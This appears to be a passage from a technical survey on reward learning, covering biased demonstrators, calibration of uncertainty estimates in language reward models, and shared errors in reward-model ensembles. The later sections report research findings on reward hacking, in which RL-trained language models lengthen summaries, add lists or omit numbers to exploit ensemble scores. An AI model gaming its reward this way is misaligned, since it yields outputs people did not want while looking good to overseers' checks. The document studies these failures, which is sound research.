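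When the robot knew the person's bias, seven of the eight kinds could make its inferences better than perfectly rational behaviour would. The exception was loss aversion. A driving simulation shows how a bias can help. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the robot learned almost nothing. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing evenly among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. That behaviour revealed more about the driver's preferences, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

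When the robot instead wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, its posterior could score worse than the prior, so it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further away. The robot inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. Such mistakes are more severe when $\beta$ is high. At $\beta = 10$, the model assigns an action that is one point better about 22,000 times the probability of the alternative, so a few actions that look worse under the true reward function can bring that function's posterior probability close to zero.

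An approximately correct model of the bias was often enough. When the type of bias was specified but its strength was unknown, the robot usually did much better than with the Boltzmann-rational model. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

These experiments don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who increased each bias gradually from zero. Chan and colleagues often gave the robot a model that left out the bias entirely, and their score penalised it for being confident as well as wrong. But they only simulated people, so their results don't show how far real people are from the Boltzmann-rational model or which biases a robot's model should include.

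### Can a robot notice that no explanation fits?

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot infer $\beta$ together with the reward. If a person's behaviour looks far from optimal under every candidate reward function, the posterior favours low values of $\beta$ for all of them. The robot can treat this as a sign that its model doesn't explain the person's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues give all reward-weight vectors the same length so that values of $\beta$ are comparable.

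One experiment used a robot arm that moved cups from a shelf to a table. Its reward functions had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the posterior favoured the correct weights and the highest available $\beta$. After a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same goal, it favoured the correct weights and a moderate $\beta$. A third demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which none of the three features captured. The posterior then spread almost evenly over the weights and favoured the lowest $\beta$.

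The third result is what a cautious robot needs, but more data can undo it. For the walker who made 180 detours in 300 walks, the robot's odds for "lawn matters" were about $10^{26}$ to 1 with $\beta$ fixed at 1. If the robot infers $\beta$ from a flat prior, the odds fall to about 4,000 to 1. But after 3,000 walks in the same proportions, with $\beta$ still inferred, they exceed $10^{27}$ to 1. The posterior concentrates more slowly when $\beta$ is low, but it still concentrates, so the robot also has to act on the low $\beta$, for instance by asking whenever $\beta$ is below a threshold.

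Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has many reward functions to choose from. They suggest collecting more varied input, since there may be no single hypothesis that explains all of it. The habitual walker would be harder to detect, because someone nearly indifferent between two paths would also choose almost at random.

How the robot responds to a low $\beta$ also matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that robots helping with physical tasks may be right to ignore corrections they can't explain. Ignoring them keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson from an accidental push, but it is risky if the person is pushing the arm away from a danger for which the robot has no feature.

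### Giving the data less weight

Tempering leaves the model as it is but raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a\mid s,R)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, five observations count as one. Lowering $\beta$ has a different effect because it changes the predicted behaviour, and therefore the estimate itself.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tests tempering on regression problems where the model wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior shifted towards increasingly complex models. The paper's "Safe Bayesian" method, which learns $\eta$ from the data, gave encouraging results on these problems, though they did not involve reward learning.

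Tempering can correct a posterior's width but not its centre. For the walker who repeats Monday's choice all week, $\eta = 0.2$ gives exactly the right width. For the habitual walker, the true value is typically $0.2\sqrt{\eta n}$ standard deviations from the centre, and this distance still grows with $n$. Keeping it within two standard deviations would require $\eta$ to be at most $100/n$, so the robot could never count its data as more than 100 walks. The robot couldn't learn this limit by checking its predictions, because it already predicts the habitual walker's choices correctly.

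Another approach is to include the bias in the model. If the robot assumes that habits shift its estimate of $d$ by an unknown amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, its posterior standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + \tfrac1n}$$

This never falls below 0.2, no matter how many walks the robot sees. The designer has to know roughly how large such habits are, but Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a rough idea can be much better than assuming no bias.

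### Inferring what the person believes

Some apparent irrationality comes from false beliefs. Suppose someone avoids an icy short cut, and their choices imply they expect to lose 1 point by taking it. They may think the chance of falling is 10% and that they would lose 10 points in a fall, or that the chance is 50% and they would lose 2. If the real chance is 10%, they would lose 1 point on average by taking the short cut under the first explanation and only 0.2 under the second.

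Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the person's beliefs about the environment alongside the reward. They look for the reward function $R$ and believed transition probabilities $\hat P$ that maximise the average over the data of

$$\log \pi(a\mid s; R,\hat P) + \lambda \log \hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The first term favours explanations of what the person did, and the second favours accurate beliefs about what happened next. The designer chooses the weight $\lambda$ based on how well they think the person understands the environment.

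Wei and colleagues tested versions of their method in a 5×5 gridworld with one goal, and all of them gave the goal the highest reward. But with $\lambda = 0.001$, high rewards also appeared far from the goal, and the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, the rewards were more accurate and impossible moves were rarer. Wei and colleagues explain that without enough weight on accurate beliefs, the method can't distinguish a truly high reward from unrealistic optimism about reaching it. They say their prior eases this problem only "to some extent".

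At least one of the method's two versions also beat the existing methods in six of nine settings on simulated walking and running tasks. But those tests measured how well the resulting policies performed, not whether the inferred rewards or beliefs were correct. The algorithms also return a single best estimate, although Wei and colleagues say standard methods could approximate the full posterior.

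The gridworld expert understood the environment correctly, so a large $\lambda$ was the right assumption. If a demonstrator overestimated the danger of ice, a large $\lambda$ would push the inferred beliefs towards the real 10% chance and make the robot overestimate how much the demonstrator minds falling. A small $\lambda$ would allow for the false belief, but the robot could not tell that belief apart from a strong dislike of falling. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

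## How well calibrated are the uncertainty estimates of language reward models?

Language reward models are open to the same errors, because their training assumes that people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They also have no posterior, so developers have to add an uncertainty estimate, and their methods measure different things.

Most methods turn this estimate into an interval of the form

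$$r(x,y) \pm k\,u(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $k$ is a multiplier that the developer picks. *RewardUQ* used $k=2$ for an ensemble of heads and $k=0.5$ for a Bayesian method. If $u$ were the correct standard deviation of a normal posterior, these would be 95% and 38% intervals. But *RewardUQ* doesn't state what probability either interval should have, so its coverage has no target to meet.

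### Ensembles and dropout

In an ensemble, $r$ is the mean of the members' scores and $u$ is their standard deviation, which serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests two kinds of ensemble. One has 20 small neural networks as heads on a frozen language model. The other has eight members, each with its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights in the language model's layers. Members with different adapters can also differ in which features of a response affect their scores.

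A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of its own spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* calculates that with five members the variance has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, the standard deviation is typically off by about 35% with five members, 27% with eight and 16% with 20. The certificate in the earlier example went wrong when the standard deviation was 9% too small. An ensemble would need about 60 members to reduce its typical error to 9%.

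The members' arbitrary offsets can also inflate the spread of their raw scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models independently and found that their scores for the same response had a median variance above 3.81 (a standard deviation of about 2 points) on every data set. Some of that spread may come from offsets.

Monte Carlo dropout gets varying rewards from a single model by computing the reward repeatedly, each time switching off a fraction $p$ of the model's internal values at random. *RewardUQ* does this 20 times on a language model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward depends on how much more likely training has made the model to write the response.

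Developers treat this spread as epistemic too, but its size depends on $p$. For a linear output with fixed weights, the standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 10%, the range that *RewardUQ* searched, would make the intervals 3.3 times wider on the same data.

### A Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head uses a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into a feature vector $z$. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, and the weights $\theta$ have a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them, based on how sharply the log posterior curves at that point. This gives

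$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the human's choice. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in the direction $d_i$. The interval therefore stays wide for combinations of features not compared in the training data, as an epistemic estimate should. But it doesn't include uncertainty about the features themselves. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights instead, which includes some of this uncertainty.

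To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and replaces every $w_i$ with 1. The correct $w_i$ is never above 0.25, so this gives each comparison at least four times its correct weight. Where the data outweigh the prior, the resulting standard deviation is at most half of what the Laplace approximation would give. With $k=0.5$, the interval then extends at most a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation in each direction, so it contains at most 20% of the Laplace posterior's probability.

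### Heads that predict a variance

A reward model can also output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains both outputs on ordinary comparisons. A larger standard deviation moves the predicted preference towards 50%, so training raises the standard deviation where the model ranks a pair wrongly and lowers it where the model is right. This approach treats the reward as random, so the standard deviation describes aleatoric uncertainty.

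Comparisons provide little information about this standard deviation. The predicted preference is 73% whether two rewards are exactly 1 point apart or their means are 2 points apart and each has a standard deviation of about 2.

The result also depends on the training loss. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) analyses a version that learns from numerical ratings. During training, the model draws a reward from its predicted distribution and incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance from the human rating $y$. The average penalty is

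$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the ratings are. In practice $\sigma$ fell to about 0.01, while maximum likelihood training kept it at a reasonable size. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains several heads of this kind, also with a squared-error loss, and uses the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. A small value may therefore reflect the loss more than any real confidence.

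### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's past errors. Suppose a developer tests the model on 999 rated responses that it did not train on. If the 900th smallest error is 1.2 points, then the prediction plus or minus 1.2 is a 90% interval for the rating of the next response.

This works for any model, accurate or not, as long as the new response and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the general theorem. Exchangeability fails if training has since changed the language model's responses. The interval is for the rating a person would give, so it combines both kinds of uncertainty without separating them. For models that score individual reasoning steps, *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a one-sided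 version that gives only a lower bound.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all responses. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested conformal intervals for models that rate answers about images. For one judge, coverage works out at about 90% overall, but it was 99.8% where the judge's rating was exactly right and 5.7% where the rating was four points off. Some drop is unavoidable, because large errors are the hardest to cover. But the intervals were no wider for the largest errors (2.9 points) than for correct ratings (3.0 points), so their width did not help identify those errors.

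### Why binary labels cannot check an interval for one reward

Most preference data consist only of choices between two responses, without ratings. These choices don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so they can't show whether an interval for one response's reward is correct.

Researchers can in principle test an interval for the difference between two rewards. Suppose the interval implies that between 65% and 75% of people prefer the first response. One label can't test this, because it only records which response one person preferred. To estimate the percentage to within 5 points at 90% confidence, researchers would need about 230 people to judge the same pair. With one label per pair, they can only check averages over many different pairs.

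In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive confidence intervals for the reward of a single response from comparisons. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the compared responses vary in every direction of feature space. These assumptions fix the zero point of the rewards. If all responses to some prompts had the same bonus added to their rewards, the intervals could be wrong and no comparison would reveal it. They also let judges differ in reliability, and fix part of that variation in advance to set the scale of the rewards. One of their main applications, testing whether two responses differ in reward, doesn't need a zero point.

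### What RewardUQ found

The most systematic comparison so far is *RewardUQ*, which tested both kinds of ensemble, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. It ran LoRA ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because they required too much compute at larger sizes. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

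The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for these two methods, which keep the language model frozen. Both did much better with Skywork models than with general ones. With general models, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better than either.

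Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. It bases this conclusion on a score derived from the intervals. Its plots of predicted probabilities cover only the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and they show that the smaller model was slightly overconfident when it had a clear preference.

To test the intervals, *RewardUQ* converts them into bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound for "$y$ beats $y'$" combines the top of the interval for $y$ with the bottom of the interval for $y'$. It then sorts comparisons into bins by upper bound and calculates

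$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(0,\ \bar y_m - \bar p^{\,\mathrm{up}}_m\big)$$

where $\bar y_m$ is the share of comparisons in bin $m$ that $y$ won and $\bar p^{\,\mathrm{up}}_m$ is the average upper bound. The name stands for expected bound calibration error. It was below 0.01 in the plots for both models, whose ordinary calibration error was below 0.1. Across all runs it was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

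These low values are weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. The formula penalises only violated bounds, so a method that always gives an upper bound of 100% scores a perfect zero. Intervals with no width can also score well. Their bounds equal the predictions, and because *RewardUQ* includes every comparison in both orders, their score is exactly half the ordinary calibration error. A model with a calibration error of 0.02 and no uncertainty estimate would score 0.01.

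Combining two separate intervals also tends to make the bounds too wide. Suppose two rewards have equal means, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so with $k=2$ the preference probability should lie between 29% and 71%, but the combined intervals give 2% to 98%. *RewardUQ* also selected its training settings partly by requiring an EBCE below 0.01 on validation data, so low values on the test set are less surprising.

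### Rewarding useful intervals

A second score is meant to stop very wide intervals from winning. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ of these are confident, the ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_T}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F+\alpha T}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The table applies it to a reward model that ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly.

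| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident predictions | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So wide that they always overlap | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Wide | 300 | 10 | 3% | 0.33 |
| Medium | 500 | 40 | 7% | 0.48 |
| No width | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.40 |

The score penalises uncertainty estimates that are too wide to be useful, but it ranks a model with no uncertainty estimate above one whose confident predictions are right 97% of the time. A developer choosing training pairs might accept that ranking, but someone who wanted the system to act without asking only when it was confident would prefer the second model. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score makes trade-offs that may not suit every use.

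*RewardUQ* also did not test any of these estimates in reinforcement learning. The omission was deliberate, to separate the quality of the estimates from the other effects of training.

### UARM: conformal intervals of varying width

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) introduces UARM, which gives each response its own conformal interval. Its reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into, say, 20 ranges that should be equally probable. For each response in a calibration set, UARM finds the smallest *k* for which the narrowest block of *k* neighbouring ranges contains the actual rating. If it takes 19 ranges to cover the ratings of 90% of these responses, rather than the 18 that perfect quantiles would need, every new response gets its narrowest block of 19 ranges.

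Pan and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least 90% if the data are exchangeable. Their proof also relies on each larger block containing the smaller ones, which can fail when ratings have two peaks, as when some people love a response and others hate it. They also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and ratings have a single peak.

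The table compares UARM with 12 other uncertainty methods on three data sets with numerical ratings. It gives the mean squared error of each method's predictions on the half of the test responses to which that method assigned the least uncertainty.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
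| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error every time, although its lead on HelpSteer was small. Part of the lead may come from better predictions of the ratings, because each method was scored on its own predictions. Like a rank correlation, this comparison depends on the order of the intervals' widths but not on their size. The intervals were designed for 90% coverage, but Pan and colleagues don't report how often they contained the rating.

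The width does matter for their intended use, which is to give uncertain rewards less weight in reinforcement learning. They convert an interval's width into a noise variance by dividing by 1.645 and squaring. For a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations is *half* the width of a 90% interval, so this formula makes the noise variance four times too large. If the rewards for a group of responses have a variance of 5, of which 1 is noise, the correct weight is 4/5, but the formula puts the noise at 4 and the weight at 1/5. Their reported experiments are all offline, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

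### Recent Bayesian reward models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that represents both kinds of uncertainty. The model describes each response with a few non-negative factors, whose random variation represents aleatoric uncertainty. Random variation in the weights shared by all responses represents epistemic uncertainty. A 2-billion-parameter version trained on 40,000 comparisons correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. The correlation between reward and response length on a difficult test fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These results show gains in accuracy and robustness, but the main experiments don't measure whether the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

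*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures calibration for a model that scores steps of reasoning. It trains an ensemble on 80% of the data and uses the rest to train a second network that turns the ensemble's outputs into a probability. The method's average Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.167 for an earlier method, QR-PRM, and it also beat three standard ways of correcting probabilities after training. Each example's calibration label was a success rate estimated from 16 simulated attempts. Such labels could also be used to test an interval, but the Brier score tests only the predicted probability.

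In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that reads example preferences before it judges a new pair of responses. It outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that people prefer the first response, with a mean and a concentration $\tau$, where a higher $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower. To test calibration, they reversed some of the example preferences and checked whether the model's choices reversed equally often. The average gap between the two rates fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64, and was smaller than for a general language model acting as judge.

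This test uses only the model's choices, so it doesn't check $\tau$. Matching the proportion isn't necessarily correct either, because a judge who saw seven of ten examples reversed could reasonably apply the reversed standard every time.

Hong, Tang and Wang also derive the concentration that minimises their training loss for a single comparison. With the uniform prior they use, it is

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}$$

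where $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the distribution close to the prior. With eight examples, $\tau^*$ is 82 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 10 if $\lambda$ is 1. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.012 and 0.09. The same calculation gives the same $\tau^*$ when half the people who judged a pair chose each response, or when a thousand people judged it instead of one. As with AVRIL, the best width under the training loss depends on a number the developer picks, and collecting more labels for a pair doesn't change it.

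## Why do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose five reward models each score a padded answer about 2 points too high. Their average is also about 2 points too high, but the standard deviation of their scores is close to zero. How often shared errors occur depends on what the members have in common.

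### Where differences between members come from

| What varies between members | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head, order of the data | Pretrained language model, preference data |
| Which comparisons each member trains on | Pretrained language model, labellers |
| Random seed used in pretraining | Architecture, source of the pretraining text, preference data |
| Model family | Much of the public text they learned from, and often the preference data |

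Most reward-model ensembles vary only the head and the comparisons, because pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning one. The members therefore start with the same features. If the pretrained model represents "detailed" and "long" in nearly the same way, and the comparisons rarely separate the two, every member is likely to reward length.

Resampling the comparisons shows how much a reward model depends on which comparisons the developers happened to collect. In a simple statistical model, the resulting spread would roughly match that uncertainty. But if most labellers in the full data set prefer longer answers, most labellers in each resample will too.

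### Copies of one pretrained model

The earliest strong evidence that this matters for language reward models comes from Gleave and Irving. They made each member by copying one pretrained model, replacing its last layer with a random one, and fine-tuning the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For each member, they counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability. Their main model had 417 million parameters.

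The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, especially with larger models and more data, but disagreement between members predicted error poorly. In the oracle test described earlier, the rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to a peak of 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculate that disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the comparisons made no significant difference.

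They also tested whether the ensemble could help choose which comparisons to label. The algorithm could reveal 4,096 labels from a pool of 92,858 comparisons. Each time, it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative. One rule picked the comparison with the average prediction closest to 50%, another picked the one on which members disagreed most, and a third followed the preferences of a randomly chosen member. None of the rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

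The failure of the 50% rule is easy to explain, because the rule favours comparisons on which people are split. The disagreement rule should avoid that problem, so its failure is more worrying. It could still have failed because all the comparisons were about equally informative. But the uncertainty estimates were also poor in the oracle test, which didn't involve choosing questions.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a similar disagreement rule with small networks trained from scratch, and it helped in about three quarters of their simulated robot and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving also thought that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough, since the correlation was still rising at 42 members. A larger ensemble would work if the main problem was a noisy estimate of the spread,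 but it would not help with errors that every member makes.

### Five separate pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this explanation by pretraining Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

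On held-out data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed much more when each picked the best of 64 candidate summaries. Two of the largest models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not, compared with under 2% by chance.

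The reward models also scored one another's choices. On average, one of the largest models gave its top-ranked summary a score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave it 2.63 and models from other runs gave it 2.35. So the model overrated its choice by 0.53 compared with models from other runs, and models from its own run shared 0.28 of this, or just over half. By the same calculation, the shared part was between 41% and 73% of the error across all three sizes and two tasks, and an ensemble from a single pretraining run can't detect it.

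Ensembles built from five pretraining runs chose better summaries than ensembles built from one. When the largest models chose among 64 summaries, a bigger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 90.0% for an ensemble from five. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, to penalise disagreement, gave 87.2% and 89.5%. At this size, the benefit came from averaging out individual errors, and penalising disagreement added nothing.

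Some errors survived even with five pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by training language models with reinforcement learning to score highly on these ensembles:

- In helpful dialogue, about half of the answers came to contain lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
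- When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Five pretraining runs were hardly better than one on this task, perhaps because every model found that saying less is a simple way to avoid contradicting the article.

The examples suggest different causes. The data contained the labellers' slight preference for longer responses, and training exaggerated it. The labellers had no apparent preference for lists, so the reward models must have generalised in the same wrong way from something else. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the training data keep the members accurate on typical responses, but all the members can extrapolate in the same direction on very different ones. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs did not disappear as the models grew.

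### How correlation limits an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic of shared errors. Suppose each of $J$ members has an error $e_j$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The error of the ensemble's mean then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

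The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of members with independent errors that would give an equally accurate mean. At $\rho = 0.65$, four members count as 1.36 and a hundred count as 1.53. $J_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.54 here, however large the ensemble is.

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

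if the members have no separate offsets. A higher correlation therefore makes the mean less accurate and the members more alike, so the ensemble looks more certain as it becomes less reliable. The table shows this for a very large ensemble with normal errors and $\sigma = 1$, using intervals that extend 1.645 standard deviations of the members' scores on each side of the mean.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Typical error of the mean | Standard deviation of members | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
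|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 99.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 42% |

Coverage is correct when the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they would for exact posterior samples. If the posterior is correct, the true reward is one more draw from the same distribution. Every member's error includes the difference between the true reward and the posterior mean, which accounts for half of the error's variance. Even exact posterior samples therefore have an effective size of at most two independent members, however many are drawn. A correlation well above 0.5 is a sign of overconfidence, but a small effective size alone is not.

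### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

To use that threshold, one has to know the correlation, and the members' scores alone can't provide it. Afrin and Shihab write member $j$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $b_j$ is an offset for the prompt. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses. Add it to the quality, and subtract it from every member's error:

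$$r_j = (q+h) + b_j + (e_j - h)$$

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores, including disagreement, but the shared error changes by $h$. For example, if $h$ is higher for answers with lists, the scores would be the same whether people value lists and the members are right to reward them, or people don't and all the members overrate them.

Telling whether ensemble members share a large error or a small one requires either an outside check or an extra assumption. One such assumption is that the members are posterior samples, which determines how large their shared error should be compared with their disagreement.

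The outside check is usually another model, which makes errors of its own. If its errors have variance $\tau^2$ and are independent of the members' errors, measuring the members against it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance of their errors. Suppose four members and the check all have independent errors with variance 1. The measured correlation between members is then 0.5 instead of 0, and the measured effective size is 1.6 instead of 4. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with independent errors would remove this distortion.

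A check that shares the ensemble members' mistakes can understate the damage those mistakes do. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the effects of reinforcement learning with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Its scores showed less damage than those of a general language model that had not been trained on that data.

### How search finds shared errors

Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect when a system generates $K$ candidates and picks the one with the highest mean score. If the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's with variance $v = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, and we set aside the prompt's offset, then

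$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement of the chosen response}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this bound. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.65$, the bound on overstatement for 32 candidates is 2.63 for one member, 2.26 for four and 2.13 for a hundred. If the errors were independent, a hundred members would lower it to 0.26. With correlated errors, using a hundred members to choose among about 200 candidates gives the same bound as using one member to choose among 32.

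The bound is more useful for showing how risk grows than for predicting its size. In simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The theorem applies to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved at each step. Afrin and Shihab say it doesn't cover reinforcement learning that breaks this condition.

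A correlation measured on ordinary responses can also miss a rare but serious flaw. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, four members have independent errors with the same standard deviation, and all four also overrate the same 1% of responses by 3 points. The flaw raises the average correlation between their errors only to 0.08, so the four members are still equivalent to 3.2 independent ones. But among 1,000 candidates, about ten have the flaw, and one of them gets the highest score about nine times in ten. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that covariance alone can't guarantee anything about rare, large errors like these.

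### Measurements on real judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured a panel of four reward models: two versions of DeBERTa, one of Gemma and one of Mistral. They used a reward model from the Llama family as a proxy for true quality. The panel's effective size was 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because even four exact posterior samples would have an effective size of 1.6. They correspond to average correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, and they also include the errors of the Llama model. Four judges with completely independent errors would appear to have an effective size of 1.5 if the variance of the Llama model's errors were 1.25 times that of each judge's. Noise on that scale is plausible, given that when Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different families, the rank correlation between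 their scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

With 32 candidates, using four judges instead of one reduced the inflation in the chosen response's score by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. But the chosen responses were only slightly better, because the quality gap between them and the best candidate shrank by 10% and 16%.

A second audit used maths problems with checkable answers, which avoids relying on another model. Five judges scored 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct solution among the attempts. This was 2.8 percentage points better than a typical single judge, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including one that penalised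 disagreement, was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct solutions.

Afrin and Shihab then used the same kind of data to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. With 80 pairs of solutions, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61. Every limit was as large as the scoring scale allowed, so the limits were valid but uninformative. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, and they estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

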